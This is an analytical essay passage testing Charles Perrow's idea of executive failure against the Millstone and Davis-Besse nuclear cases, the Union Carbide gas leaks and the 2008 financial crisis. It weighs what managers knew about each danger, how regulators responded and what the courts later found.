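By the end of 1997, the NRC officially attributed the problems at Millstone to culture. Its *Notice of Violation and Proposed Imposition of Civil Penalties* (1997) described a "deficient safety culture" that plant and corporate managers had fostered, and said that management had recognized many of the cultural problems by August 1991. The NRC had criticized too much emphasis on cutting costs in an earlier review, but in the 1997 letter it blamed leadership and standards and did not mention the budget. Marty Bowling, whom Northeast brought in to lead the recovery of one reactor, also named "ineffective leadership" as the root cause in an article in *Nuclear Engineering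 International*.

Perrow objects that a safety culture grows only where top managers want or at least tolerate it. At Northeast it would have cost them money. Workers who felt free to report defects would have reported more of them, and each defect would have needed repairs, staff or a shutdown, the expenses the strategy was meant to avoid. Time reported that the company's bonus system rewarded employees who did not raise costly safety issues. Northeast replied that it had a second set of bonuses for employees who raised them, but Galatis never received one.

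The company's early attempts at reform support Perrow's account. In 1992 it began a program to improve "people, culture, and management", among other things, while continuing to hold down costs. Four years later, according to an internal document, 38 percent of employees did not trust management enough to raise concerns willingly.

In October 1996 the NRC ordered Northeast to let outsiders oversee its treatment of workers who raised concerns. The NRC (1999) lifted the order in March 1999, and two of the reactors eventually restarted. Culture can apparently change, but Northeast's did so only after the company had replaced its managers and could not sell power from Millstone until the NRC was satisfied. This is consistent with Perrow's view, because by then safety was in the executives' interest.

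Two contract workers lost their jobs in 1997 after criticizing a valve maintenance manual. The NRC (1999) found that their supervisor had recommended the firings and a department manager had supported them. This happened after the order on outside oversight, when the company's leaders had strong reason to avoid another case of retaliation. Lower managers do not always obey, and they may also have started some of the earlier harassment themselves.

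### Did the executives know?

Millstone clearly meets the first two of the four tests. Executives chose the cuts and the board let them continue. Their staff warned them in memos, reports and letters. BP's refining executives had also read alarming audits, but at Northeast an engineer warned the president himself about a specific defect, and the company's own consultants then supported the engineer.

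Whether executives knew of the danger is harder to establish. They could find reassurance in rising profits, the absence of a serious accident, and the NRC's decision to let Northeast buy another nuclear plant, Seabrook in New Hampshire, despite the agency's own complaints about Millstone. Their forecast of competition had the date wrong, but Connecticut did eventually deregulate its electricity industry. MacAvoy and Rosenthal stop short of Perrow's conclusion. They write that management may not have destroyed the company deliberately, but that it took an "apparent" risk of doing so. They mean mainly the risk that regulators would close the plants, not the risk of a meltdown.

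Hindsight also makes any ignored warning harder to judge fairly, and lawyers preparing a case look for the worst memos. Perrow points out that no other nuclear utility has had its files opened so fully, so nobody can say whether Northeast's were unusually alarming. An NRC study cited by Time offers some outside comparison, finding that Northeast's workers filed safety and harassment allegations at three times the industry average.

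The events of 1995 and 1996 are the best evidence against an honest mistake. In 1995 the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, the industry's own safety body, took the unusual step of meeting with Northeast's board. The NRC's executive director also met with the board and described the plants' problems in detail. The trustees thanked him and promised to do better. The following year they approved a plan to cut costs by another 40 percent over five years. Criticizing this decision does not require hindsight, because people with no obvious reason to exaggerate had already warned the trustees. Fox said publicly that the job cuts would not undermine safety, and he may have believed it, but by then he had little basis for doing so.

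On the last test, the risk was serious, but Perrow overdramatizes it. The NRC found no harm to public health, and emergency cooling systems exist to keep a small leak from becoming a meltdown. But the agency found that violations had at some point left those systems inoperable or unreliable at the second reactor, the one with the leaking valve. It did not say that they were in this condition during the repair.

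The evidence supports a narrower charge than Perrow's. Northeast's executives kept cutting costs even though they knew that their plants were run-down, that staff were breaking federal rules and that employees were afraid to speak. This is executive failure by Perrow's own definition. He also claims that the executives were "ordering their subordinates to break the law", but he presents evidence only of budgets that made compliance difficult and of punishment for people who complained. The minutes of the board meeting that approved the 40 percent cut would be better evidence, especially if they recorded any discussion of safety.

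### Remedies for executive failure

In the book's ninth chapter, *The Enduring Sources of Failure*, Perrow concedes that proving executive failure takes a great deal of evidence, which usually appears only when a case reaches court. He still applies the term to President George W. Bush's neglect of warnings about terrorism before September 11, 2001, while admitting that this is only his judgment. Because the charge is easy to make without such evidence, it needs strict tests.

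Workers and neighbors cannot vote out a corporation's executives the way voters can replace a government, and directors tend to choose people like themselves. Northeast's board kept Fox on after all three reactors had closed. Perrow therefore prefers regulation, backed by lawsuits when companies break the rules. He also wants smaller organizations and smaller stores of dangerous material, so that any one failure does less damage.

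Perrow accepts that nuclear plants will have to rely on regulation, but he also suggests moving a reactor's fuel pool to a separate site, which he thinks would cost only a little more. A loss of power can disable both the reactor and the cooling of its pool. Separating them follows normal accident theory's old advice to loosen the coupling between dangerous parts, and it would offer some protection whatever the executives' motives.

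Perrow credits Connecticut's regulators more than the NRC with stopping Northeast. They refused to let the company pass the cost of the shutdowns on to its customers, which made neglect expensive in a way the fines had not. But the company bore that cost, and Fox and Busch kept their settlements.

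## The Davis-Besse nuclear plant: the regulator and the problem of proof

Perrow blamed Millstone's long decline partly on the NRC, the federal agency that had watched it happen. Much of his evidence about why the agency was weak comes from Davis-Besse, a nuclear plant on Lake Erie about 20 miles east of Toledo, Ohio. In March 2002, workers there found that acid had eaten a hole the size of a pineapple in the reactor's steel lid. Perrow suspected executive failure at the plant's owner, FirstEnergy, but he lacked records like those that lawsuits had opened at Millstone.

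### How the hole formed

At Davis-Besse the reactor core sits in a steel vessel full of hot water under high pressure. The water contains boric acid, which helps control the nuclear reaction. The vessel's lid, called the head, was 18 feet across and about six inches thick, and 69 tubes called nozzles passed through it. GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in *Nuclear Regulation* (2004) that some nozzles had cracked, water had leaked out, and the acid had eaten through the carbon steel of the head. Only a stainless steel lining less than a third of an inch thick still held the water in. The lining was not designed to hold pressure, and it had begun to bulge and crack.

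If the lining had burst, cooling water would have poured out of the reactor. GAO reported that the core would probably have melted if the backup safety systems had also failed. Perrow thought they would have failed, because debris would have blocked the screen on the emergency pump. The NRC later made a preliminary estimate that the reactor could have run for another 2 to 13 months before the head gave way, though it warned that little was known about how fast such damage grows.

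Signs of the leak had been accumulating since 1998. The reactor normally lost no more than about 0.06 gallons of water a minute from unidentified sources, but that year the loss rose as high as 0.8. A faulty relief valve caused most of the increase and hid the leak in the head, much as one failure disguised another in Perrow's account of Three Mile Island. But after FirstEnergy repaired the valve in 1999, the loss stayed between 0.15 and 0.25 gallons a minute, still above the normal rate.

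Between late 1998 and May 2001, workers cleaned boric acid off the building's air coolers 28 times, which had seldom been necessary before. Filters on the radiation monitors clogged hundreds of times and collected particles of rust. According to Nuclear Engineering International, FirstEnergy later said it had recognized all of these problems but not their "collective significance".

### The postponed inspection

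In spring 2001, the operator of the Oconee plant in South Carolina found large cracks running around several nozzles, which could make a nozzle snap off. That August the NRC asked the operators of similar reactors to inspect their nozzles by December 31 or explain why they could safely wait. An inspection meant shutting the reactor down. FirstEnergy wanted to wait for Davis-Besse's next refueling shutdown, on March 31, 2002. The NRC's staff drafted an order to close the plant, but then agreed to a shutdown in mid-February.

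Perrow writes that every other vulnerable plant complied. GAO found one more exception, a reactor at the D.C. Cook plant, which the NRC allowed to run until mid-January because it had already been idle for about a month that fall.

The lining did not break during the extra six weeks, but waiting until March 31, as FirstEnergy had asked, would have used up most of the two months in the NRC's lowest estimate. The company had an obvious financial reason to wait. During its 2000 refueling, it had spent about $23 million on replacement electricity over 42 days, or more than half a million dollars a day. The two-year closure that followed the discovery cost it about $640 million.

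The NRC's inspector general concluded that the staff had allowed the delay largely out of concern for FirstEnergy's finances, according to ENR's *NRC Chairman Blasts IG Report on Ohio Nuclear Plant*. The inspector general also thought the agency had come close to demanding "absolute proof" of a safety problem before it would act. NASA's managers had made a similar demand of Thiokol's engineers the night before the Challenger launch.

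The NRC (2003) called the report "seriously inaccurate and misleading" and said that FirstEnergy's agreement to close early had made the order unnecessary. *Regulating the NRC* (Schaefer, 2002) reported that the agency had also argued that it had weighed the danger from cracked nozzles and would have closed the plant at once if it had known about a hole. That is a fair distinction, but the NRC had asked for the inspection to find out the nozzles' condition.

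Considering costs was not improper in itself. In the 1990s the NRC had openly adopted a policy of weighing the cost of its demands against the risk they removed. GAO raised a more serious criticism. Its consultants examined the risk estimate behind the decision and found that the NRC had underestimated the danger, and that even its low figure exceeded the risk it generally accepted. The NRC took more than a year to provide a rationale for the decision.

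### What the inspectors saw

The NRC kept inspectors at the plant, and they knew about the leakage, the acid and the rust. A FirstEnergy official said that in 2000 he had shown one of them a report with photographs of rust-colored acid on the head. The inspector did not remember it, but told GAO he would not have thought it significant. The regional inspector who oversaw that year's examination of the head did not know about the NRC's own bulletins on acid corrosion. An NRC inspection report from 1999 described the clogged filters as a "distraction to plant personnel". The agency rated FirstEnergy a good performer, so the plant got fewer inspections.

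Most of this is organizational failure in Perrow's sense, since people lacked the knowledge or the time to do their jobs well. It is also consistent with Reason's point that bad news reaches decision makers in scattered and ambiguous pieces. The NRC's regional office was short of staff and had sent people to plants with worse reputations. It had no senior project engineer for Davis-Besse for most of the year beginning in June 1997, and again from September 1999 to May 2000.

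GAO made five recommendations, and the NRC rejected two. It saw no need for specific guidance on when to close a plant. It also refused to develop a method for spotting early signs of declining safety, saying this would mean managing the plants itself. The NRC complained that GAO had ignored how heavily it must rely on companies for complete and accurate information, and GAO replied that the NRC should not rely on them too much.

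### Perrow's explanation of regulatory failure

Perrow thought the NRC's weakness had political causes. The agency gets most of its money from fees paid by the companies it regulates (about $546 million of its $626 million budget in 2004). In his view, utilities therefore want less regulation both to avoid expensive repairs and to keep their fees down. They pursue both aims through Congress, which sets the fees and supervises the agency.

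The fees probably matter less than he suggests. A utility cannot withhold its fee to punish a strict inspector, and Congress could cut the regulator's budget just as easily if taxes paid for it. The fees give the industry an extra reason to lobby, but its influence depends on whether members of Congress listen.

Perrow's best example comes from the years after the Millstone scandal. In 1997 the NRC put a record 13 plants on its watch list and closed several reactors, and the operators' profits fell. Pete Domenici, a senator from New Mexico who supported nuclear power, headed the subcommittee that controlled the agency's budget. He commissioned a study from consultants who also worked for the industry. He then said the NRC could manage with $90 million less and 700 fewer employees, almost a quarter of its staff. The tougher inspections ended soon afterwards. David Lochbaum, a nuclear engineer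 at the Union of Concerned Scientists, told a reporter that the NRC was "as good a regulator as Congress permits it to be".

The order of events supports Perrow, though the NRC said it eased off because the plants had by then run long enough to reveal any serious design flaws. His account also assumes that the agency had once been stricter. He writes that shutdown orders were common in the 1970s and early 1980s, but GAO found that the NRC had ordered an operating plant to close only once in its 28 years, in 1987, after finding control-room staff asleep at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania. Perrow may have been counting less formal orders. But if the NRC had almost never been willing to close a plant, pressure from the Senate in the late 1990s cannot be the main reason it hesitated in 2001.

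The inspection system that the NRC introduced in 2000 gives Perrow some further support. It kept minor findings out of inspection reports, so they no longer included the leakage at Davis-Besse, which was within the legal limit. According to documents Perrow cites, an NRC task force intended to blame the new system in part for the poor inspections, but the staff removed that section before publication. That looks like an agency protecting its policy, much as Sagan would have expected. Even so, the 1999 reports had mentioned the leakage, and nobody acted on them.

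The evidence about campaign money is weaker. FirstEnergy gave more to George W. Bush's campaigns than any of 29 other utilities, and its chief executive served on Bush's energy transition team. The industry raised $6.5 million for Bush or the Republican National Committee between 1999 and early 2004. Perrow admits that nobody has connected these donations to how FirstEnergy ran the plant. He also repeats *Time*'s charge that the industry vetoes candidates for the commission, but says he knows of no evidence that proves it.

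In *Why do regulatory organizations fail?*, a post on his blog Understanding Society, the philosopher Daniel Little observes that complexity and tight coupling, which were central to Perrow's earlier theory, play only an incidental part in this explanation. Perrow explains the failures of regulators by "interests, influence, and power". Little adds that tighter coupling might even improve an agency such as the NRC, if it connected inspectors, technical experts and commissioners more directly. GAO's findings support his point, since the people who saw the rust did not know what it meant, and the specialists who might have known never heard about it.

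Little's reading also makes Perrow less of a fatalist than his reputation suggests. If regulators fail because of who influences them, a country with different politics could do better. In *Regulatory thrombosis*, an earlier post, Little argues that France and Germany regulate better. Perrow thought state ownership had worked well in Europe, but Japan made him cautious because TEPCO, Fukushima's operator, had falsified inspection records under a government he considered a strong regulator.

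### Andrew Siemaszko and the courts

Andrew Siemaszko became the lead system engineer at Davis-Besse in 1999. By his own account, which Perrow follows, he tried to clean the acid off the head during the 2000 refueling but could not finish in one day. When he came back, the scaffolding was gone, and managers had signed a report saying the head was clean. He protested, and the company told him the rest could wait until the next refueling. In 2002 he finished the cleaning and found the hole.

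FirstEnergy moved Siemaszko to other work, where he argued that two of the plant's coolant pumps needed new shafts. He says managers told him to sign a report declaring the matter resolved, resign, or be fired. He refused to sign and lost his job. The company said he had performed poorly. When Perrow's book appeared in 2007, Siemaszko was facing federal charges of misleading the NRC, and Perrow presented him as a whistleblower whom the regulator was trying to jail.

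In January 2006 FirstEnergy's nuclear subsidiary admitted that its employees had knowingly given the NRC false information while trying to postpone the inspection, and it agreed to pay $28 million to avoid prosecution. Federal juries convicted David Geisen, an engineering manager at the plant, in 2007 and Siemaszko in 2008 for their part in the deception, and acquitted a contractor. An appeals court upheld both convictions in 2010, and neither Geisen nor Siemaszko went to prison.

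The verdict makes Siemaszko a poor witness against his superiors, and Perrow had relied heavily on him. But it does not show that he invented his story about the scaffolding, since he could have objected to the unfinished cleaning and later helped his employer hide it. The company's admission strengthens the NRC's defense, because the agency had relied partly on false statements when it decided on the delay.

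Perrow is inconsistent about what the executives knew and did. He introduces Davis-Besse as a case in which top managers overruled repeated warnings from engineers. A few pages later he concedes that he cannot show conclusively that they knew about the plant's condition or blocked repairs, and says only that reports by a watchdog group strongly suggest it. The prosecutions did not settle the question, since no senior executive stood trial. Prosecutors proved that people at the plant had lied about past inspections, but not that anyone knew about the hole or that anyone at headquarters had asked for the lies. Correspondence between the plant and headquarters in the fall of 2001 would be the best evidence of headquarters' role.

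Even the age of the hole was disputed. The NRC's inspection team had concluded that the corrosion went undetected for at least four years. In 2007 the NRC learned that FirstEnergy had commissioned an analysis suggesting the hole could have formed in as little as a few weeks. If so, much of the rust and acid from previous years was weak evidence of it. But the company had ordered the analysis for a dispute with its insurer, where a sudden failure would presumably have helped its case.

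### The bribes for House Bill 6

In 2019 Ohio passed House Bill 6, which included a $1 billion rescue for Davis-Besse and a second nuclear plant. FirstEnergy had funded the $60 million scheme behind the bill. Larry Householder, the speaker of the Ohio House, used the money to win power, elect allies, pass the bill and defeat an attempt to repeal it. A federal jury convicted him in March 2023, and he is serving 20 years in prison, according to ABC News' *Ex-FirstEnergy executives reindicted in Ohio in $60 million corruption scheme* (2026). Prosecutors had long since obtained an admission from the company, according to Insurance Journal's *Jury Can’t Reach Verdict in Corruption Trial of Fired FirstEnergy Execs* (2026).

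The cases against the executives were harder to prove. Ohio charged Chuck Jones, FirstEnergy's former chief executive, and Michael Dowling, once its top lobbyist, with bribing Sam Randazzo. The company had paid Randazzo $4.3 million shortly before the governor made him head of the commission that regulates Ohio's utilities. Prosecutors say he then helped draft and promote House Bill 6. Randazzo died by suicide while facing charges. The defense argued that he had stolen money meant for his clients, according to WYSU's *Hung jury in bribery and corruption trial of former FirstEnergy executives* (2026).

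On March 31, 2026, after more than a week of deliberation, the jury told the judge it could not agree. News From The States reported that Dave Yost, then attorney general, said 10 of the 12 jurors had favored conviction. One obstacle was whether Randazzo counted as a public official when he received the money. In his *Motion for Acquittal Under Criminal Rule 29(C)*, Jones argued that Randazzo did not, and that a single payment could not amount to a "pattern" of corruption.

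A grand jury indicted both men again in June, on 22 counts between them. They deny wrongdoing. In July Yost's successor, Andy Wilson, expected the retrial to begin in the fall, according to the Ohio Manufacturers' Association's *FirstEnergy Corruption Case Heads Back to Trial* (2026). The two also face a federal racketeering indictment from January 2025 (News From The States, *FirstEnergy public corruption trial begins*).

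Householder's conviction shows that FirstEnergy's money could buy legislation, which makes Perrow's suspicions about its campaign donations more plausible. It also supports his claim that elites decide which dangerous systems stay in use, because the bill was meant to rescue two aging reactors. But it provides little evidence about the hole, because the bribery took place 17 years after the discovery, involved state officials with no authority over nuclear safety, and bought a subsidy rather than lenient inspections.

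### Bhopal, Institute and "an accident waiting to happen"

After March 2002, everyone who looked at the photographs of Davis-Besse could see what the rust meant. Perrow knew how misleading the clarity of hindsight can be. He describes how, after a disaster at one Union Carbide chemical plant, inspectors passed another of the company's plants, in West Virginia, shortly before it leaked.

On December 3, 1984, poisonous gas escaped from the company's plant in Bhopal, India, and drifted over a sleeping shantytown. At least 2,000 people, and perhaps as many as 8,000, died almost at once. Several safety devices had been out of order for months. To save money, managers had removed the refrigerant from the tank that overheated. A scrubber meant to neutralize escaping gas could handle eight tons at most, while the tank held up to 70.

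Union Carbide then inspected a similar plant in Institute, West Virginia. It called conditions there exemplary but spent about $5 million, mainly on a system for tracking gas leaks and a taller venting tower. Federal OSHA inspectors also examined the plant and passed it.

Eight months after Bhopal, on August 11, 1985, operators at Institute moved a toxic chemical into a spare tank. They did not know that the tank had a heating blanket set to switch on when it received material. The tank's high-temperature alarm was out of service and its level gauge was broken. The tank blew. The new tower was too short, and nobody had programmed the new tracking system to recognize the chemical. About 135 people went to the hospital. OSHA returned, found hundreds of "constant, willful violations", and called the leak an accident waiting to happen.

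Perrow concludes that "inspections tell us little", because inspectors find whatever the plant's recent record leads them to expect. This is awkward for him because he wants strong regulation, and regulators depend on inspections. He also let a plant's record shape his own judgment, as he later did over Fukushima. On the page before this story, he writes that if any plant was ever waiting for an accident, it was Bhopal. He had better grounds than OSHA did, because Union Carbide's own inspectors had warned of inadequate instruments at Bhopal before the leak.

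The accident at Institute is strong evidence against Reason's hope that specialists can find latent conditions before they do harm. Two teams inspected the plant with Bhopal in mind, and both approved it. A dead alarm and a broken gauge are the kind of defects Reason wanted inspectors to catch, if they existed at the time of the inspections. The accident fits Perrow's original theory better, since that theory predicts that nobody will foresee how a forgotten heating blanket might combine with a broken gauge.

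His later charge against executives is more open to challenge, because Perrow has to show that someone understood a weakness at the time, while Reason only has to show that it existed. Writing about the NRC's thousands of rules, Perrow acknowledged that we often do not know which problems are trivial until an accident happens. A nuclear plant typically writes up several thousand problems every year, and the rust at Davis-Besse was one of them.

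But a charge about what people knew can avoid hindsight in a way that a list of defects cannot, because dated documents show what they knew at the time. FirstEnergy's statements to the NRC were false when its employees made them, months before anyone saw the hole. The case also allows a comparison that most accident investigations lack. The NRC sent its request of August 2001 to the operators of a dozen reactors with cracked nozzles or a high risk of them, and all of these operators had heard the same warning and faced the cost of an early shutdown. Ten of the reactors were due for inspection by the end of the year. FirstEnergy asked for the longest delay, and its employees lied to get it.

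## The 2008 financial crisis: accident or knowing choice

In 2010 two pairs of scholars explained the 2008 financial crisis as a normal accident. Perrow replied in the same volume that it was not an accident, because the people in charge had known what they were risking. Economists have checked whether bankers sold their own houses and shares before prices collapsed, which bears on this dispute. The nuclear cases lacked this kind of evidence.

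### How mortgage losses spread

A lender that keeps a home loan takes the loss if the borrower stops paying. In the years before the crisis, lenders sold many of their loans to banks, which pooled thousands of them and sold investors securities backed by the borrowers' payments. The banks divided each pool into layers, so that losses would reach the top layer last. Rating agencies could then give that layer their highest grade, AAA, even when the loans were subprime (made to borrowers with weak credit). Banks also pooled these securities into new ones called collateralized debt obligations (CDOs).

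Other firms sold a kind of insurance on these products, the credit default swap. The seller collects regular payments and promises to pay out if a loan or bond defaults. Unlike ordinary insurers, sellers of swaps did not have to set aside enough money to cover their promises. Guillén and Suárez (2010) report in *The Global Crisis of 2007–2009* that $3 trillion to $4 trillion of CDOs and $35 trillion to $45 trillion of swaps were outstanding at the end of 2007.

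Bankers had expected securitization to move risk away from banks, but most of the buyers were other heavily indebted financial firms. House prices in 20 large American cities doubled between 2000 and 2006, then fell by more than 30 percent. As borrowers defaulted, banks could not tell which competitors were solvent, and in the summer of 2007 they stopped lending to one another. When the investment bank Lehman Brothers went bankrupt in September 2008, more than 700,000 parties had contracts with it. The insurer AIG, which had sold swaps on a huge scale, needed a rescue that Guillén and Suárez put at $180 billion.

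### The crisis as a normal accident

Guillén and Suárez argue that American finance became complex and tightly coupled from the late 1990s on. Large firms had divided the work among specialists, often in London, far from headquarters, and few people, if any, understood all of it. The inventors of the new securities knew their risks reasonably well, but competitors copied the products without understanding them. Nobody could calculate the risks from experience, because lenders had no record of how new borrowers would behave in a slump.

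The tight coupling came largely from debt. Lehman, Bear Stearns and Morgan Stanley came to hold more than $30 of assets for every dollar of shareholders' money. At that ratio, if the assets lose little more than 3 percent of their value, the shareholders' money is gone. The contracts were also hard to get out of. Banks tailored most of them to a particular buyer and traded them privately, so owners had no central market where they could sell them or check their price.

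Guillén and Suárez trace both properties to political decisions:

- In the early 1990s, lobbyists persuaded Congress and regulators to shelve several plans to supervise derivatives, the family of contracts that includes swaps.
- In 1996 the Federal Reserve let banks hold smaller reserves if they used credit derivatives to limit their risks.
- In 1999 Congress repealed the Depression-era law that had separated commercial banks from securities firms.
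- In 2000 Congress put swaps beyond the reach of both agencies that might have supervised them.
- In 2004 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) allowed the big investment banks to take on more debt.

The last item is weaker than it looks, because GAO found in 2009 that some of these banks had carried more debt relative to their capital in 1998. AIG is a better example of what the new rules made possible. It set up one small savings bank and bought another, which brought it under the Office of Thrift Supervision, an agency with almost no expertise in derivatives. For several years that office alone supervised the London division that sold the swaps.

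Palmer and Maher (2010), in *A normal accident analysis of the mortgage meltdown*, argue that the component that failed was the mortgages, which defaulted in unusual numbers. Low interest rates and a government policy of encouraging loans to less creditworthy households had created the conditions for these defaults. The defaults then set off interactions that financial elites and officials were "ill-equipped to control". Palmer and Maher allow that wrongdoing may also have played a part. UC Davis' *Organizational Crime*, in a summary of their research, reports that they think much wrongdoing comes from mindless routine rather than from weighing costs and benefits.

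The coupling half of this explanation is convincing. Guillén and Suárez argue that the system might have survived the fall in house prices if firms had borrowed less and had had a central market for their contracts. The complexity half fits less well, because a nationwide fall in house prices is one large failure rather than a combination of small ones, and its effect on mortgage securities is easy to follow, even though it was a surprise where the losses appeared.

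### Perrow's reply

Perrow (2010), in *The meltdown was not an accident*, agreed that the financial system was complex and tightly coupled but denied that this had caused the crisis. He argued that key people knew they were exposing their firms, their clients and society to great risks. "Complexity and coupling only made deception easier and the consequences more extensive," he wrote.

Perrow also rejected a cultural explanation, similar to Vaughan's account of Challenger, in which bankers and regulators shared beliefs about markets, imitated one another, and became victims of their own ideas. He accepted that such beliefs can influence many employees and much of the public. But he argued that financial elites had crafted the beliefs and changed the rules to serve themselves, fully aware that harm might follow. He considered calling this "knowing malfeasance" in a passage that Econlib, an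 economics website, quotes in a critical review of the volume.

In the abstract for a talk he gave that April, published on CISAC's *Markets, Information, and the Spreading of Risks* (2010), Perrow presented his argument as an extension of his earlier work on executive failure. He called the structural and cultural explanations "valuable but incomplete", a milder judgment than the one in his chapter.

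The Econlib review disputes the claim about ideology. It points out that officials mostly presented the new rules as modernization, and that free-market economists were outsiders who instead wanted to rein in the government-backed mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. These economists had also warned that tying banks' capital requirements to credit ratings would corrupt the ratings. This is a good objection to the view that regulators were devoted to free markets. It is weaker against Perrow, who thought elites used free-market ideas to "mask or justify narrow interests". Elites who used the ideas this way would be expected to ignore the parts that would cost them money.

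Perrow's claim that elites shape risky systems is well supported in the case of the 2008 crisis. Part of the support comes from Guillén and Suárez, whom he was criticizing, because their history describes the industry lobbying to defend the rules it wanted. His claim that elites acted knowingly needs different evidence, and he described his own as "anecdotal".

### Did mortgage traders sell their own homes?

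In *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble*, Cheng, Raina and Xiong (2014) examined how bankers handled their own money for evidence of what they believed about house prices. They reasoned that someone who expected a crash would sell a home, or at least not buy another, whatever his employer paid him to do. They sampled 400 midlevel managers, such as traders and vice presidents, from the registration list for the securitization industry's main conference in January 2006. They used public records to trace every home these managers had owned since 2000.

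For comparison, they did the same for 400 stock analysts who did not cover homebuilders and 400 lawyers outside real estate. The analysts worked for similar firms and their pay had also been rising, so comparing them with the managers helps to separate the managers' beliefs from the effect of large bonuses.

| | Securitization managers | Stock analysts | Lawyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second homes bought and moves to a more expensive home, per 100 homeowners, 2005 | 12.1 | 7.0 | 8.2 |
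| Homes sold without a replacement, per 100 homeowners, 2005 | 2.4 | 4.4 | 6.0 |
| Estimated return on homes and cash, 2000–2010 | 32.8% | 34.9% | 35.7% |

The managers bought more homes in 2005 than either comparison group and sold fewer. Cheng and colleagues compared the results of the managers' and analysts' home trades over the decade with what they would have had by keeping the homes they owned in 2000. After adjusting for age, they found that trading had cost the managers 2.7 percentage points more than it cost the analysts. Managers who sold mortgage securities did worse than those who bought them, although one would most suspect the sellers of knowing better. The managers were also especially eager buyers in Southern California, where the bubble was much larger than in New York.

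These results are strong evidence that the average manager did not expect a general housing crash, but they do not show that he thought the loans he was packaging were good. The managers were not subprime borrowers, and a trader could believe that a particular pool of loans was bad while expecting his own house to gain value. Cheng and colleagues could not see the managers' other investments, so some may have bet against housing elsewhere. The study also leaves out top executives, the people Perrow accused.

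### Did bank chiefs sell their shares?

*Bank CEO Incentives and the Credit Crisis* (Fahlenbrach and Stulz, 2010) studied the chief executives of 95 American banks. At the end of 2006, the median chief executive held shares and options in his own bank worth about eight times his pay for that year. James Cayne of Bear Stearns had more than $1 billion at stake, and Richard Fuld of Lehman had $911.5 million.

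If the bank chief executives had expected a crash, they would have had good reason to sell their shares. Fewer than a quarter of them reported selling any in 2007 or 2008, apart from some sales tied to stock options. Fahlenbrach and Stulz also looked for transactions that would have protected the executives against a fall in the share price and found none. The average executive lost $31.5 million, about half the value of the shares he had held at the end of 2006, and the median loss was $5.1 million.

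They also found that banks whose chief executives had more money at stake did worse. An increase of one standard deviation in a chief executive's stake was associated with a shareholder return 9.6 percentage points lower between July 2007 and December 2008. They suggest that these executives took risks they believed would benefit shareholders.

This is good evidence against the idea that bank chiefs saw the collapse coming and sold their shares. It is weaker evidence about whether they knew they were running a serious risk, because many had already taken out a great deal of money. Lucian Bebchuk and his coauthors calculated that the top five executives at Bear Stearns received about $1.4 billion from bonuses and share sales between 2000 and 2008, and those at Lehman about $1 billion. Bhagat and Bolton (2011) quote their conclusion that the influence of pay on risk-taking "should not be dismissed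 but rather taken seriously". Fahlenbrach and Stulz also excluded sales in which an executive used stock options to buy shares and sold them at once, so they may have missed some cashing out.

The third reason is that shareholders were not the only people in danger. In a bank with $30 of assets for every dollar of shareholders' money, shareholders can lose only that dollar. Any further loss falls on lenders or, if the government steps in, on taxpayers. A chief executive whose interests match the shareholders' may therefore accept a risk that is bad for everyone else. MacAvoy and Rosenthal had complained that executives in the Millstone case served themselves at investors' expense. The bank study suggests that aligning executives' interests more closely with investors' would not have protected the public.

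### Warnings and fraud

In his 2012 essay, Perrow lists those who gave warnings for years before 2008, including risk assessors inside the firms, government agencies and the investor Warren Buffett. He adds that just before the collapse, Goldman Sachs bet against loans it was selling to clients. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Cheng and colleagues quote, wrote that "alarm bells were clanging inside financial institutions".

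But people with no stake in the bankers' bonuses were also offering reassurance. In 2007, with subprime defaults already rising, the International Monetary Fund judged that financial institutions had enough capital to absorb their direct losses. Goldman's bet is also a problem for Perrow, because it shows that a bank that expected trouble could protect itself. The banks that didn't protect themselves probably did not expect trouble on that scale.

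A 2005 Lehman report is the most revealing document, because it estimates losses on subprime loans under five assumptions about house prices. Bet On It's *Conditional Insight, Unconditional Disaster* reproduces the results from a paper by the economists Christopher Foote, Kristopher Gerardi and Paul Willen. Lehman's analysts projected losses of between 1 and 6 percent in the three favorable scenarios, 11.1 percent if prices stopped rising, and 17.1 percent if prices fell by 5 percent a year, a scenario they named "meltdown". Willen told HousingWire that only the meltdown threatened any AAA-rated securities, and that the analysts gave it a probability of 5 percent.

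Foote, Gerardi and Willen conclude in *Why Did So Many People Make So Many Ex Post Bad Decisions?* that the crisis came from excessive optimism about house prices, not from insiders deceiving outsiders. The Lehman report supports them on the optimism, but it also helps Perrow, whose definition of executive failure requires knowledge of a danger, not certainty of disaster. One chance in 20 is a large risk for a firm with so little capital of its own. A case against Lehman's executives would need evidence that the estimate reached them and that they understood what it meant for the whole firm. The best place to look would be the minutes of the meetings where they set the firm's borrowing and mortgage holdings.

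There was also deception, though the proven cases are narrower than Perrow's charge. Goldman paid $550 million in 2010 to settle SEC charges over a CDO. It had not told the buyers that a hedge fund betting against the CDO had helped choose its contents. In 2013 a jury found Fabrice Tourre, a Goldman vice president who had worked on the deal, liable for fraud. Cheng and colleagues note that in such lawsuits, most of the emails in which people mock mortgage securities as garbage come from those who put the CDOs together, and rarely from top executives.

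Angelo Mozilo, the head of the mortgage lender Countrywide, fits Perrow's description better. In 2006 he called one of his company's loan products "toxic" in an email. He then sold about $140 million of shares acquired through stock options. Fahlenbrach and Stulz left out such sales when an executive reported exercising the options and selling the shares together. The SEC charged Mozilo with fraud and insider trading, and he settled in 2010 for $67.5 million without admitting wrongdoing.

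The evidence supports executive failure at particular firms more than a knowing choice by financial elites as a group. Most bankers seem to have believed that house prices would hold up. Some of them sold securities they despised, and their executives borrowed so heavily that a modest error in predicting house prices could ruin the firm.

### Looser coupling or different people

Perrow treated accident and knowing choice as rival explanations of the crisis, but the same decisions appear in both. Much of the tight coupling in a nuclear plant comes from the physics of the reactor, but in finance executives chose it when they decided how much to borrow, and lobbyists helped keep the rules permissive. A bank chief who borrows $30 for every dollar of capital does so deliberately, even if he doesn't foresee how his bank will fail.

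The explanations still lead to different remedies. If the structure was at fault, regulators should change it. Guillén and Suárez would let banks remain large and inventive but make them borrow less and trade derivatives in an open market. Palmer and Maher also want to reduce complexity. If the fault lay in knowing choices, the remedies are prosecution, recovery of bonuses, and less influence for the industry over its own rules. Cheng and colleagues caution that new pay contracts may not prevent the next crisis if bankers sincerely believe that prices cannot fall.

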